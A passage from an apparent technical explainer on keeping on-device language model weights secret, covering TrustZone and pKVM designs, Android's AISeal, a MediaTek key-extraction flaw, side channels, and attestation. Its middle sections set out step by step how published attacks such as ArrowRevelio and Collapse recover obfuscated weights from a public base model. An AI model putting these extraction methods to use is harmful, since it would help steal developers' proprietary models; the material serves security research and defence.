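4. The trusted app checks the data for tampering and decrypts it.

The normal world can write to the space during the second step, but it can read only encrypted data there. Protecting the memory after the data arrives also avoids copying gigabytes from an unprotected area into a protected one.

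TZ-LLM loads the model's weights while the model is already processing the prompt. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the program can load the next weights before it needs them. Suppose a model has four parts, and each takes one second to load and one second to use. If the program loads everything before it starts computing, the whole process takes eight seconds. If it loads each part while computing with the previous one, the process takes five seconds, or four if the first part is already in memory.

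In practice, the steps take unequal times and compete for the same processor cores, because moving data, decrypting it and some of the model's own calculations all use the main processor. TZ-LLM always gives priority to the model's calculations, then to whichever loading step the model needs soonest. It also breaks the loading steps into small pieces so that it can interrupt them, and these interruptions reduced the time to the first token by up to 16.2%.

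After answering a request, TZ-LLM releases memory starting with the model's last layers. It keeps the first layers loaded for as long as the phone can spare the memory, so the next request can start immediately. The system adds and removes memory only at the end of the protected region, so the region stays contiguous.

### How TZ-LLM shares the NPU

Most of an NPU driver's code handles power, clock speed and scheduling, none of which needs access to the data. TZ-LLM leaves that code in the normal world. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the secure world and only starts the model's jobs and detects when they finish.

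When the model needs the NPU, the secure driver places an empty job in the normal driver's queue. When that job's turn comes, the normal driver hands over the NPU. The secure driver first blocks the normal world from controlling the NPU and redirects the NPU's signals to the secure world. It then waits for any unfinished job from the normal world to end before it lets the NPU read secure memory, because an app's unfinished job could otherwise read the weights.

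The normal driver could repeat a job or run jobs in the wrong order, so the secure driver numbers every job and runs only the one with the expected number. The NPU can reach only the memory set aside for the model, and the secure driver can't control other secure devices.

### What TZ-LLM costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, all quantised to 8 bits, on an Orange Pi 5 Plus. They compared TZ-LLM with the simple secure design and with two unprotected versions, one that loads the weights from storage at the start of each request and one that already has them in memory.

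| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple secure design | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected, loading from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected, already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer in two benchmarks; 2.5–3.7× overhead in a third | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The large improvements over the simple design are weak evidence of practicality, because that design doesn't use the NPU at all. The unprotected version that loads from storage is the best baseline for measuring the overhead of protection, since it saves memory in the same way. Compared with that version, users would wait somewhat longer for an answer to begin and would barely notice a difference afterwards.

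The delay TZ-LLM adds depends on the prompt's length. Compared with an otherwise identical unprotected version, it was 2.5–22.3% for 32 tokens, 22.2–55.3% for 128 tokens and 10.2–15.2% for 512 tokens. With a short prompt, both versions spend most of their time reading from storage, and TZ-LLM can decrypt the weights during the reads. With a long prompt, it can decrypt them while the NPU is busy. Medium-length prompts leave less time for this. The researchers also filled much of the board's memory to make free space hard to find, so the delay should be shorter on a phone with more free memory.

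Other apps slow down slightly. Scores in Geekbench, a general speed test, fell by up to 6.7% while the system was loading the model and processing a prompt. Apps that used the NPU at the same time as the model lost up to 3.8% of their speed, on top of the normal slowdown from sharing it.

Compression reduces the overhead of this kind of protection, because there is less to load and decrypt. The 8-billion-weight model would take up about 4.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, including the scales, which is a little over half its size at 8 bits. A phone with storage as fast as the board's could read Gemma 4 E2B's 0.8 GB, excluding its lookup tables, in about 0.4 seconds. These figures are estimates, because Wang and colleagues didn't test 4-bit models.

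Models with many experts benefit less. TZ-LLM loads every expert, even those it won't use. A secure version of Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced could load only the selected experts, but the normal world's file system would have to read them from storage. Anyone who controlled the operating system could then see which experts the model had selected.

### ASGARD and unmodified NPU software

TZ-LLM needs a custom secure driver for each type of NPU. Wang and colleagues examined the open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could extract a similar small driver from it, but they built only the Rockchip version. ASGARD avoids this work by running the model in a protected virtual machine with its own copy of Linux, where the NPU maker's closed-source software runs unchanged.

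ASGARD, a system by Moon and colleagues, extends pKVM so that it can assign the whole NPU to one virtual machine. When the virtual machine requests the NPU, pKVM changes the address tables so that only that machine can control the NPU and no other device can read the machine's memory. pKVM also resets the NPU before reassigning it, to erase leftover data. On the older chips that ASGARD targets, the reset has to rely on the NPU's own firmware to erase its memory, so pKVM first reloads a genuine copy of the firmware.

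Running a full copy of Linux adds a lot of trusted code. The researchers reduced the virtual machine's image to about 17.4 MB by removing everything the model didn't need, but a flaw in that copy of Linux could still expose the weights.

Interrupts are the main source of overhead. When the NPU reaches an operation it can't perform, it interrupts the processor. Android handles the interrupt, so the processor has to leave the virtual machine and then return to it. ASGARD plans the network's execution to reduce these exits. For SSD-MobileNetV1, an object detector, this cut the exits from 13 to 2, and the protected version then ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one.

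In that best result, the new plan probably saved more time than the virtual machine added. An unprotected network might benefit from a better plan too, so the result doesn't mean that protection makes a network faster. It also doesn't transfer directly to a language model, which repeats its calculations for every token. Even a few exits per token would add up to hundreds in an ordinary answer.

Unlike TZ-LLM, ASGARD wouldn't have to move apps' data to create a contiguous region of memory, because pKVM can protect scattered pages. But when the virtual machine has an NPU attached, Android must keep all of the virtual machine's memory in place from startup to shutdown. For a language model, this would tie up several gigabytes.

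Wang and colleagues decided against protecting individual pages because the second address table slows down every app. In their tests, it lowered Geekbench scores by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. They also point out that the table doesn't control what devices can read. ASGARD restricts device access by putting the IOMMUs under pKVM's control. The slowdown matters less on a phone that already runs pKVM, since its apps probably already experience most of it.

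ASGARD returns only the network's final answer, such as the label for an image, and keeps the confidence scores inside the protected memory. A language model could similarly choose each token there and return only text, withholding the logits, which would block the simplest way of recovering the output layer.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm plans to replace this mixture of techniques with the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension to its newer Armv9 processors. CCA adds a third kind of protected space, called a realm, for virtual machines. The hardware tracks which memory pages belong to realms, so a realm can grow without needing one contiguous block of memory, and the secure world can't read it. CCA would remove pKVM's dependence on the manufacturer's TrustZone software.

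Moon and colleagues cite a design by Siby and colleagues that uses CCA to protect models on devices, but add that no chip with CCA was available at the time. In 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that mobile devices still lacked hardware for confidential virtual machines. Without such a chip, researchers have to estimate CCA's speed with simulators or other hardware, which can't reliably predict how long a phone would take to produce its first token. They also cite Arm's CCA documents when discussing future hardware that encrypts memory, which TrustZone doesn't do.

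### What Android phones use

Google has based its own plans on pKVM. In 2025 it reported that pKVM had passed a security evaluation by the testing laboratory Dekra at SESIP Level 5, the highest level. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* says the standard requires resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge, and that Android phone makers will have to use isolation of the same quality for various security functions.

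The certificate is good evidence that the hypervisor is well built. It covers pKVM but not the software that a company puts inside a virtual machine, or the NPU driver that a protected language model would need. pKVM also still depends on the secure world, where, as Google notes, many products have lower certification or none.

On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a protected virtual machine for AI features on Android. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) had already listed it in May as part of Android 17. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, explain that an assistant needs a combined record of the user's emails, messages, calendar and activity across apps. AISeal is meant to keep that record private even if an attacker takes full control of Android.

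Several services can share one virtual machine, which saves memory and battery power. The first is an encrypted database of personal information. Google supplies AppSearch, its existing search software, as an example, but phone makers can use their own database. The plan also includes running language models and agents inside the virtual machine. An assistant could then look up the user's appointments, summarise them and send out only the summary, so the original entries would never reach Android.

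For now, AISeal protects user data and not model weights. Ang and Jiang describe a future integration that would run models through AICore, the Android service that provides Gemini Nano. The weights would then also be in protected memory while the model runs. To keep them secret from the phone's owner, Google would also have to encrypt the model file with a key that only the virtual machine could use, but Ang and Jiang present AISeal as a protection for personal data. Google would gain little by hiding Nano's weights on phones while Chrome stores a readable copy on desktop computers.

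Google hasn't named the phones that have AISeal. According to elbalad.news' *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, the protected database has started to reach Android devices, MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro chip supports AISeal, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips will too. The article warns that a compatible chip doesn't prove that a phone's assistant runs inside the virtual machine. It also reports that Google is working on giving the virtual machine direct access to the phone's AI accelerator. ASGARD addressed the same problem on an Orange Pi-class chip.

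Some existing features may already use pKVM. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* lists it among several technologies that protect the data behind suggestions such as Magic Cue, but doesn't specify which feature uses which technology.

Even with the full version of AISeal, an attacker who compromised Android could read what the user typed and what the assistant replied. Android runs the keyboard and the screen, and AISeal's controls allow the final answer to pass back to it. The stored messages and calendar entries would stay hidden, except for anything the answer revealed.

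### Flaws in the trusted code

Every design described here fails if an attacker finds a serious flaw in the software it trusts. In 2026, Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, disclosed such a flaw in phones with MediaTek chips. TechRadar's *'Smartphones were never designed to be vaults'* reports that Ledger's researchers connected a switched-off Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a computer by USB and extracted its root keys before Android loaded. They could then decrypt the phone's storage and recover the PIN, all in less than a minute.

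MediaTek had sent phone makers a fix on 5 January 2026. TechRadar puts the share of Android phones affected at about one in four. Ledger attributed the problem partly to Trustonic, whose secure operating system runs in the TrustZone of many phones. Trustonic disputes this, saying in Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones* that the same version of its software has no such problem on other makers' chips. If Trustonic is right, the fault lies in MediaTek's platform and could also affect phones with other secure operating systems.

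The researchers took personal data, not a model, but a design such as TZ-LLM also relies on a root key in the hardware. An attacker who obtained that key could decrypt the model file on another computer without breaking into secure memory.

Such a flaw does more lasting damage to a model's secrecy than to a user's privacy. A user can install the fix, and an attacker would need to get hold of each victim's phone. Someone who wants the weights can buy an unpatched phone and keep it offline. If a company has sent the same model to many types of phone, one vulnerable type can expose it, and no later update can make the weights secret again. The company could limit the damage by refusing to send new models to phones with outdated software, but it would need a reliable way to check what software a phone is running.

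### Physical attacks and side channels

Neither design protects the contents of memory from physical attacks such as a cold-boot attack, in which the attacker cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future chips that encrypt memory, and Moon and colleagues assume that the attacker uses only software. These assumptions suit AISeal's purpose better than TZ-LLM's, because an attacker who wants a user's data may never have physical access to the phone, while an owner who wants the weights can take it apart.

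Both papers also exclude side channels from their threat models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TZ-LLM creates two new ones. The normal world supplies the secure memory, so it can see the size of each set of weights. It also schedules the NPU, so it can see how long each job takes. The researchers expect these measurements to reveal the model's architecture but not its weights. They suggest loading dummy data and running dummy calculations to hide the real sizes and times.

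The same measurements could also reveal roughly how long the user's prompt and the model's answer are, which Wang and colleagues don't discuss. TZ-LLM keeps the key-value cache in a second secure region, which starts at the size of the prompt and grows with each generated token. Since the normal world supplies this memory too, a compromised operating system could estimate both lengths from the region's size and growth. It could also estimate them from the number of NPU jobs.

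A compromised operating system is also a stronger side-channel attacker than an ordinary app. In TZ-LLM, it decides when the model's threads run and sets the NPU's clock speed. An owner with a probe and control of the normal world could also benefit by holding the NPU at a constant speed, as Alhalawani and colleagues did with the Raspberry Pi's processor. Secure memory would not block the NPU's emissions.

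## Shielding part of the model and obfuscating the remaining weights

TZ-LLM and ASGARD both protect the NPU itself, which requires a custom driver or a modified hypervisor. Another approach leaves the GPU or NPU under the ordinary operating system but never gives it the real weights. The TEE sends it a disguised copy, the GPU or NPU does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE corrects the result. Researchers call this approach TEE-shielded partition and the disguise weight obfuscation.

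### How the TEE corrects the result

Let X hold the activations, with one row for each token, and let W be a secret weight matrix. The layer has to calculate XW, in which each column of W produces one output number per token. (These columns play the same role as the rows of W in the earlier formula z = Wh.) The work then proceeds in four steps:

1. The TEE turns W into a disguised matrix W′ and puts it in ordinary memory.
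2. The GPU calculates XW′.
3. The TEE uses its secret key to convert XW′ into XW.
4. The TEE performs the lighter operations that follow, such as normalisation, and sends out the input for the next layer.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) traces this division of labour to Slalom, a system that hid the user's inputs and checked the GPU's work. Later schemes adapted it to hide the weights. In many of them the GPU receives X itself, so they protect the company's model but not the user's text.

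The obvious disguise is to add a matrix R of random numbers:

W′ = W + R, so XW = XW′ − XR.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is secure but useless. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, XW takes about 4.2 million multiplications per token. XR takes just as many, and only the TEE can do them because R is secret, so the TEE saves no work compared with calculating XW directly.

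Memory is a problem too, because R is as large as W. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues put the secure memory of small devices at 128 MB or less, while the masks for a model with 7 billion weights would take several gigabytes. They estimate that removing such masks could make the model a hundred times slower.

A practical disguise therefore needs some regular structure that makes it cheap to remove. Attackers can look for the same structure.

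### The four usual disguises

Zhou and colleagues found that the weight transformations in seven published schemes are all built from four basic disguises. The last column of the table gives the TEE's work per token for the same 2,048 by 2,048 matrix.

| Disguise | W′ | How the TEE recovers XW | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | WΠ | (XW′)Π⁻¹ | Reordering 2,048 numbers |
| Column scaling | WD | (XW′)D⁻¹ | 2,048 divisions |
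| Sparse mask | W + S | XW′ − XS | About 42,000 multiplications if S changes 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | XW′ − (XA)Bᵀ | 8,192 multiplications at rank 2 |

Π puts the columns in a secret order, and D multiplies each column by its own secret number. S is a matrix of mostly zeros. A and B each have r columns, where the rank r is small. Their product ABᵀ can change every weight in W. The TEE avoids multiplying by this full matrix by first multiplying X by A, which leaves only r numbers per token, and then multiplying those by Bᵀ.

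*TransLinkGuard* (2024) permutes the model's weights, using different secret orders for adjacent layers, so the TEE rearranges each layer's output to match the next. The paper claims that an attacker is then no better off than someone who can only query the model, and that the TEE's work for a single layer is less than 0.01% of the model's arithmetic.

TSQP, a scheme for quantised models, uses scaling. *NNSplitter* (2023) changes only about 0.002% of the weights with a sparse mask, and keeps the changed weights within the model's original range of values so that they don't stand out.

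LoRO uses a low-rank mask and saves secure memory by building the masks for all layers from a few shared factors. Xiong and colleagues report that it makes the model 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times slower when everything runs in the TEE. ArrowCloak combines permutation, scaling and a low-rank mask.

The TEE's corrections can take a long time even when they need little arithmetic. In a prototype by Zhou and colleagues, the GPU multiplied 768 tokens by a 768 by 768 matrix in about a quarter of a millisecond, and the TEE then took 5.9 milliseconds to remove a rank-2 mask. One complete block of BERT, an older language model, took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak. Of that time, the TEE's corrections took 461 milliseconds, moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 390, and the GPU's work took 6. The prototype ran Python code and passed data through sockets, so a finished product should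 be much faster, but every protected multiplication would still require sending data to the TEE.

*Amulet* (2025) also points out that TSQP has to send the inputs of every non-linear layer to the TEE. Amulet keeps those layers on the GPU and reports running 8 to 9 times as fast as a model entirely inside the TEE.

### Why permutation and scaling fail

Suppose W has two columns, (3, 4) and (1, 0). The TEE swaps them, then multiplies (1, 0) by 5 and (3, 4) by 2. The GPU receives the columns (5, 0) and (6, 8).

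For the input (1, 2), the GPU returns 5 and 22. The TEE divides by 5 and 2 to get 1 and 11, then swaps them to get 11 and 1. These are the correct outputs, since 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.

The disguise has changed each column's position and length but not its direction. An attacker can exploit this if the developer made the secret model by fine-tuning a public one, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. For example, if the public model's columns are (2.9, 4.1) and (1, 0.1), the attacker can compare them with the disguised columns by cosine similarity.

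| Disguised column | Similarity to (2.9, 4.1) | Similarity to (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| (6, 8) | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

The matches reveal the secret column order. The attacker can then shrink each disguised column to the length of its public counterpart, which gives about (3.01, 4.02) and (1.005, 0). Both are closer to the secret columns than the public columns were, because the disguised columns include the changes from private fine-tuning.

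Matching is even easier in a real model. Two unrelated random columns of 2,048 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.02, so the correct match stands out.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) turns this weakness into an attack called ArrowMatch. The attack finds the order of the columns from their directions, then queries the protected model for labelled examples and uses them to adjust the columns' lengths. The researchers tested it on four language models, seven datasets and five obfuscation schemes. They report that it recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy and that the copies performed about as well as if the models had been unprotected.

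Earlier attacks used the same idea. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack on ShadowNet, an earlier scheme. The attack removes the mask, then finds each filter's position by looking for the nearest filter in a public model. Xiong and colleagues also used a public model to undo permutation, scaling and sparse masks before they proposed LoRO.

### ArrowCloak's shared mask

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a defence against their own attack. It adds a multiple of one secret vector v to every column before shuffling them:

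w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where wᵢ is the original column and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. To undo this, the TEE needs only one extra product, Xv, which it can reuse for every column. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that ArrowCloak increased the distance between the directions of disguised and public columns more than 900 times. On an Intel processor with a TEE, the total overhead was 2.83 times lower than for shielding the whole model.

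In a version of the example with three numbers per column, the secret columns are (3, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 2), and v is (0, 0, 1). Adding 50v to the first column and −70v to the second gives (3, 4, 51) and (1, 0, −68). Both now point almost along the third axis, so an attacker can no longer identify them by comparing directions. But an attacker who ignores the third number still has (3, 4) and (1, 0), which the mask did not change.

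A real v doesn't lie along one axis, so the attacker must first find its direction. The mask itself makes this easy, because it is the largest thing that the disguised columns have in common. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues built an attack called ArrowRevelio around this observation:

1. Subtract the average column and use the singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the disguised columns vary most.
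2. Remove this direction from both the disguised and the public columns.
3. Match the remaining parts one to one, choosing the matching with the highest total cosine similarity.
4. Estimate pᵢ and the amount of mask in each column, then subtract the mask and divide by pᵢ.

The attack needs one disguised copy and the public model, but no queries or training data. In tests on three models, its estimate of the mask's direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. Across six combinations of models and tasks, including image generators, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94.4–99.5% of test inputs. Attacking a BERT model took less than 12 seconds.

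ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that breaking it would require solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. In LWE, the attacker is given a matrix A and the vector b = As + e, and must find the secret s. The errors e are small and random, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. Rewriting ArrowCloak's equations in this form doesn't prove that they are as hard to solve as LWE. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE.

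Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found other gaps in the argument. It treats the changes made by fine-tuning as the random errors e, but the disguised matrix also depends on those changes, and LWE requires A and e to be independent. The argument also multiplies both A and s by a scale before rounding them to integers, so their product is scaled twice while b is scaled only once. These gaps leave the security claim unsupported, but the evidence that ArrowCloak is insecure comes from the attack.

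A stronger mask could use many secret vectors instead of one. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tested this on a BERT model with 768 numbers in most columns.

| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Agreement with the original | TEE's correction work, relative to doing all the protected multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
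| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The model labeled sentences as positive or negative, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But at that rank, correcting the GPU's results takes as much arithmetic as not using the GPU at all. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, likewise describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

### Collapse

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on all four disguises at once. They first proved that any efficient combination of the four can be written as

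W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where L is the low-rank mask. An attack on this general form therefore covers every scheme built from these disguises, including new combinations.

Many schemes change their secret keys regularly so that an attacker can't study one obfuscated copy of the weights for long. Collapse exploits this by comparing several obfuscated copies of the same matrix. In the main version, the sparse mask stays the same across the copies and everything else changes.

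The attacker first works out which columns correspond in different copies. They take 32 columns from each of two copies and count how many independent directions the 64 columns contain. Suppose both copies have rank-2 masks. If the two sets come from the same 32 original columns, there are 36 directions, 32 from the model and 2 from each mask. If one column differs, there are 37. By swapping columns in and out, the attacker can match all the columns without knowing their original order.

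The second step removes the low-rank masks. The attacker compares two separate blocks of columns from a pair of copies. The weights in the two blocks point in different directions, so any directions the blocks share must come from the masks. Repeating this with a second pair, for a total of four copies, lets the attacker calculate the mask in each column and subtract it.

In the third step, the attacker matches the columns to those of a public base model by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates their lengths. Individual weights that differ unusually from the public ones probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker queries the original model to collect labelled examples, at most 1% as many as in the original training set, and fine-tunes the whole model on them.

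Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base, and the language models Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. The tasks were classifying images and judging the meaning or sentiment of sentences. For the black-box baseline, they fine-tuned the public model on the same examples without using the disguised weights. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

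| Scheme | Fine-tuning the disguised weights directly | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four disguises combined | 39.7% | 90.0% |
| *Black-box baseline* | | *62.5%* |
| *No protection* | | *91.1%* |

By this measure, the obfuscation schemes added almost no protection. The LoRO result contradicts Xiong and colleagues' claim that their scheme limited attackers to 0.94 times the black-box accuracy. They had tested it against their own attack, which wasn't designed to remove a low-rank mask.

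The black-box baseline may be too low. On the sentiment task, where guessing scores 50%, Qwen2.5 1.5B reached only 69.5% after training on about 670 sentences. A language model of that size would probably do considerably better with a good training method. A higher baseline would narrow the gap, but the schemes would still fail because the recovery was nearly perfect. In three runs on one BERT model, Collapse put all the columns in the right order and found more than 99% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed.

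The result for TSQP is less certain. TSQP trains a deliberately "dissimilar" model and then scales it, but Zhou and colleagues describe testing each scheme's matrix transformation and may have left out the special training. If so, the full scheme might be harder to break than their result suggests.

None of the tasks involved writing text. A model can label sentences correctly despite small errors in its weights, but a chatbot's errors could build up over a long answer. The ArrowRevelio tests provide some evidence of this. The rebuilt image generators, which also work in many successive steps, produced the right subjects but got fine details wrong.

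Changing the keys more often can make the Collapse attack easier, because each change gives the attacker another copy to compare. Never changing the key would deny the attacker the four copies Collapse uses, but ArrowRevelio needs only one. Zhou and colleagues also describe how to adapt Collapse to schemes that change the sparse mask each time, but they report no tests of that version.

### A disguise that mixes rows and columns

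All four disguises fail for a common reason, which is that each disguised column still comes from a single original column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a fifth disguise that mixes columns in pairs. With the earlier columns (3, 4) and (1, 0), the TEE could calculate

(3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 4) and 2 × (3, 4) + 7 × (1, 0) = (13, 8).

Neither mixed column, (6, 4) or (13, 8), points in the same direction as an original column, (3, 4) or (1, 0). The TEE can still undo the mixing with little computation, since 7 × (6, 4) − 3 × (13, 8) = (3, 4) and (13, 8) − 2 × (6, 4) = (1, 0). It applies the same multiplications and subtractions to the GPU's outputs instead of to the columns.

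A sixth disguise mixes the rows of W in the same way and changes the inputs to compensate. Together with the sparse and low-rank masks, this gives

X′ = XM₁ and W′ = M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are the secret mixing matrices. When the GPU multiplies X′ by W′, M₁ and M₁⁻¹ cancel. The TEE then undoes M₂ and subtracts the masks. One BERT block took 903 milliseconds in the prototype, about the same as with ArrowCloak.

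Against this extended disguise, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as the black-box baseline's 62.4%. Results varied between tests. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on the sentiment task, the attack reached 66.9%, compared with a baseline of 51.2%, while for two other combinations of model and task it fell well below the baseline. An attacker who kept the better of the attack and baseline models in each of the nine tests would average 65.6%, but that 3.2-point gain over the baseline alone is small enough to be chance.

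The more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues tested the new disguise against an unchanged version of Collapse, the attack it was designed to defeat. ArrowCloak had also held up well against the attack it was designed to stop. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, claim no general security guarantee, and leave attacks aimed at M₁ and M₂ to future work.

If the TEE mixed only the columns, W′ would be close to the public base model's matrix multiplied by M₂. Each column of M₂ has just two non-zero entries, so an attacker with the public model could look for the pair of public columns that best explains each disguised one. Mixing the rows as well makes this attack much harder, because the attacker has to find two unknown matrices together, but the attack hasn't been shown to be infeasible.

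GroupCover, an earlier scheme, also mixes groups of weight vectors, but it chooses the groups by the distances between vectors. Zhou and colleagues point out that the distances in the public model are similar, so an attacker may be able to guess the groups.

### When there is no public base model

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all compare the disguised weights with the public model the victim's developer started from. A different model with the same architecture isn't enough. When Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using an independently trained GPT-2, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model scored 51.8% on a task with two possible answers. With the correct base model, they matched every column and the rebuilt model scored 91.1%.

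The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which public model the developer fine-tuned. For each candidate, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues measured the gap between each column's best and second-best matches. The gap averaged 0.80 for the true base model and 0.009 for the other candidate. Fine-tuning a public model therefore exposes a developer to these attacks even if the developer doesn't name the model.

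Without a base model, the first two steps of Collapse would still remove the low-rank masks, because they compare disguised copies only with each other. The attacker would be left with columns of unknown order and length, plus any sparse mask. To make a working model, the attacker would have to find the order and lengths some other way, perhaps by comparing each column's outputs with the inputs that the TEE sends to the next layer, if the scheme leaves those inputs undisguised. Neither paper tested this, so it is unclear how much protection a truly private model would have.

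As published, the attacks could apply to Gemini Nano, which is based on Gemma, but not to Apple's models, which have no known public base.

A developer who starts from a public model could also avoid disguising it. If the secret is a small LoRA adapter, the GPU can multiply by the public weights W while the TEE handles the adapter BA:

XW + (XB)A.

For the rank-8 adapter described earlier, the TEE would do about 33,000 multiplications per token, less than 1% of the GPU's work, and the GPU would never receive the adapter in any form. The adapter would still affect the inputs to later layers, so the TEE might need to disguise those inputs. *TEESlice* (2024) takes a related approach to defending against attackers who have public models. It divides the network into a backbone and private slices, and assumes that the device returns only final labels, without scores.

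### How quantisation limits the disguises

Most of these schemes treat weights as ordinary decimal numbers, but phones store quantised weights. *TZ-LLM* (Wang et al.) cites TSQP's argument that earlier partition schemes are incompatible with quantisation. TSQP avoids the problem by using quantisation-aware training, so a developer can't simply apply it to a finished model.

Permutation works with quantised weights because the TEE can move a column's integers without changing them. Scaling also works, but a quantised weight is s · q, where s is the scale and q is an integer, so multiplying a column by a secret number changes only s. The TEE can keep the scales while the GPU multiplies by the integers, but the attacker then sees every integer.

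These integers are enough to reveal a column's direction. In the example from the first section, quantisation turned the weights 0.42, −0.70, 0.13 and 0.28 into 4, −7, 1 and 3. The two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.999, so an attacker could match the integers to a public model. Phone formats often use several scales within one column, and keeping all of these scales secret in the TEE would somewhat distort the direction an attacker recovers. But the GPU would then have to return a separate subtotal for each group of weights, greatly increasing the data the TEE has to process.

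Additive masks are less suited to quantized weights because adding a large mask to a 4-bit integer produces a number that no longer fits in 4 bits. Increasing the scale to make it fit would lose the weights to rounding, as happened with a single outlier in the first section.

Arithmetic that wraps around would keep the masked numbers within a fixed range, but the TEE can recover the finished sum only if the range is large enough to hold it. A sum of 2,048 products of 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations can reach about ±2.1 million, so each masked weight would need about 22 bits instead of 4. The model would need more than five times as much memory and would no longer suit the NPU's fast low-precision circuits.

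Pairwise mixing needs fewer bits per weight. If the TEE replaces two columns with their sum and with the first plus twice the second, integers of up to 7 can grow to 21, which fits in 6 bits. Mixing the rows in the same way raises the maximum to 63, which fits in 7 bits. A 4-bit model would therefore have to run as an 8-bit one, at roughly twice the size. Small mixing numbers also leave the attacker fewer possibilities to test.

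Permutation, scaling and sparse masks that stay within the original range are therefore the only obfuscation methods that fit into 4 bits without extra overhead, and all three leave the columns' directions largely intact. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu, Ouyang and colleagues report results for 4-bit language models, but rounding alone is unlikely to stop an attacker from matching the columns.

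## Attestation and watermarks

The four usual ways of disguising a fine-tuned model's weights don't keep them secret from someone who has the public base model, so protected memory remains the stronger defence. But a company that relies on protected memory must decide which phones should receive the key that decrypts the model. Remote attestation helps by giving the company's server a signed statement from the phone's hardware about the software on the phone.

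A genuine phone with unmodified software could still be running the wrong model, so a phone maker may want to check the model separately. A company that finds a suspiciously similar model in a competitor's app instead needs evidence that the model is a copy. This evidence can come from a watermark, a hidden pattern that the company places in its model in advance and can later test for.

### How remote attestation works

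Suppose a company wants to send an encrypted model only to phones that will keep it in protected memory. The process has six steps:

1. The phone's secure hardware holds a secret signing key, and Google, Apple or the phone maker certifies the matching public key.
2. Each time the phone starts, every stage of the software measures the next stage before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
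3. The company's server sends the phone a random number, called a challenge.
4. The protected software creates a new pair of keys. The hardware then signs a statement that contains the measurements, the challenge and the new public key.
5. The server checks the signature, the challenge and the measurements.
6. The server encrypts the model's key with the new public key. Only the protected software has the private key needed to decrypt it.

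The challenge prevents replays. Without it, an owner could save a valid statement, modify the phone and send the old statement a month later.

Phones can also tie a key to their software without contacting a server. *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022), a slide deck from the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes how Android calculates a secret key for each protected virtual machine. Android calculates the key from a secret in the chip and measurements of all the software from the bootloader (the program that starts Android) to the app. If an attacker alters the hypervisor, the phone calculates a different key, which can't decrypt a model encrypted with the original.

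### What Google's and Apple's services check

On Android, an app can ask the secure hardware to create a key and issue a chain of certificates for it. The chain starts with a root certificate from Google, and each later certificate has a signature that can be checked using the one before. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the chain on a separate server, because a compromised phone could accept a false one. A valid chain shows that the key is in hardware Google believes to be secure and that the properties listed in the key's certificate are correct. These include the phone's boot state and whether its bootloader is locked, according to documentation by A-SIT Plus.

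Some older phones issue similar certificates in software, using a signing key that anyone can read in Android's source code. Attackers can forge these certificates, so the server must also check that the chain starts with Google's root.

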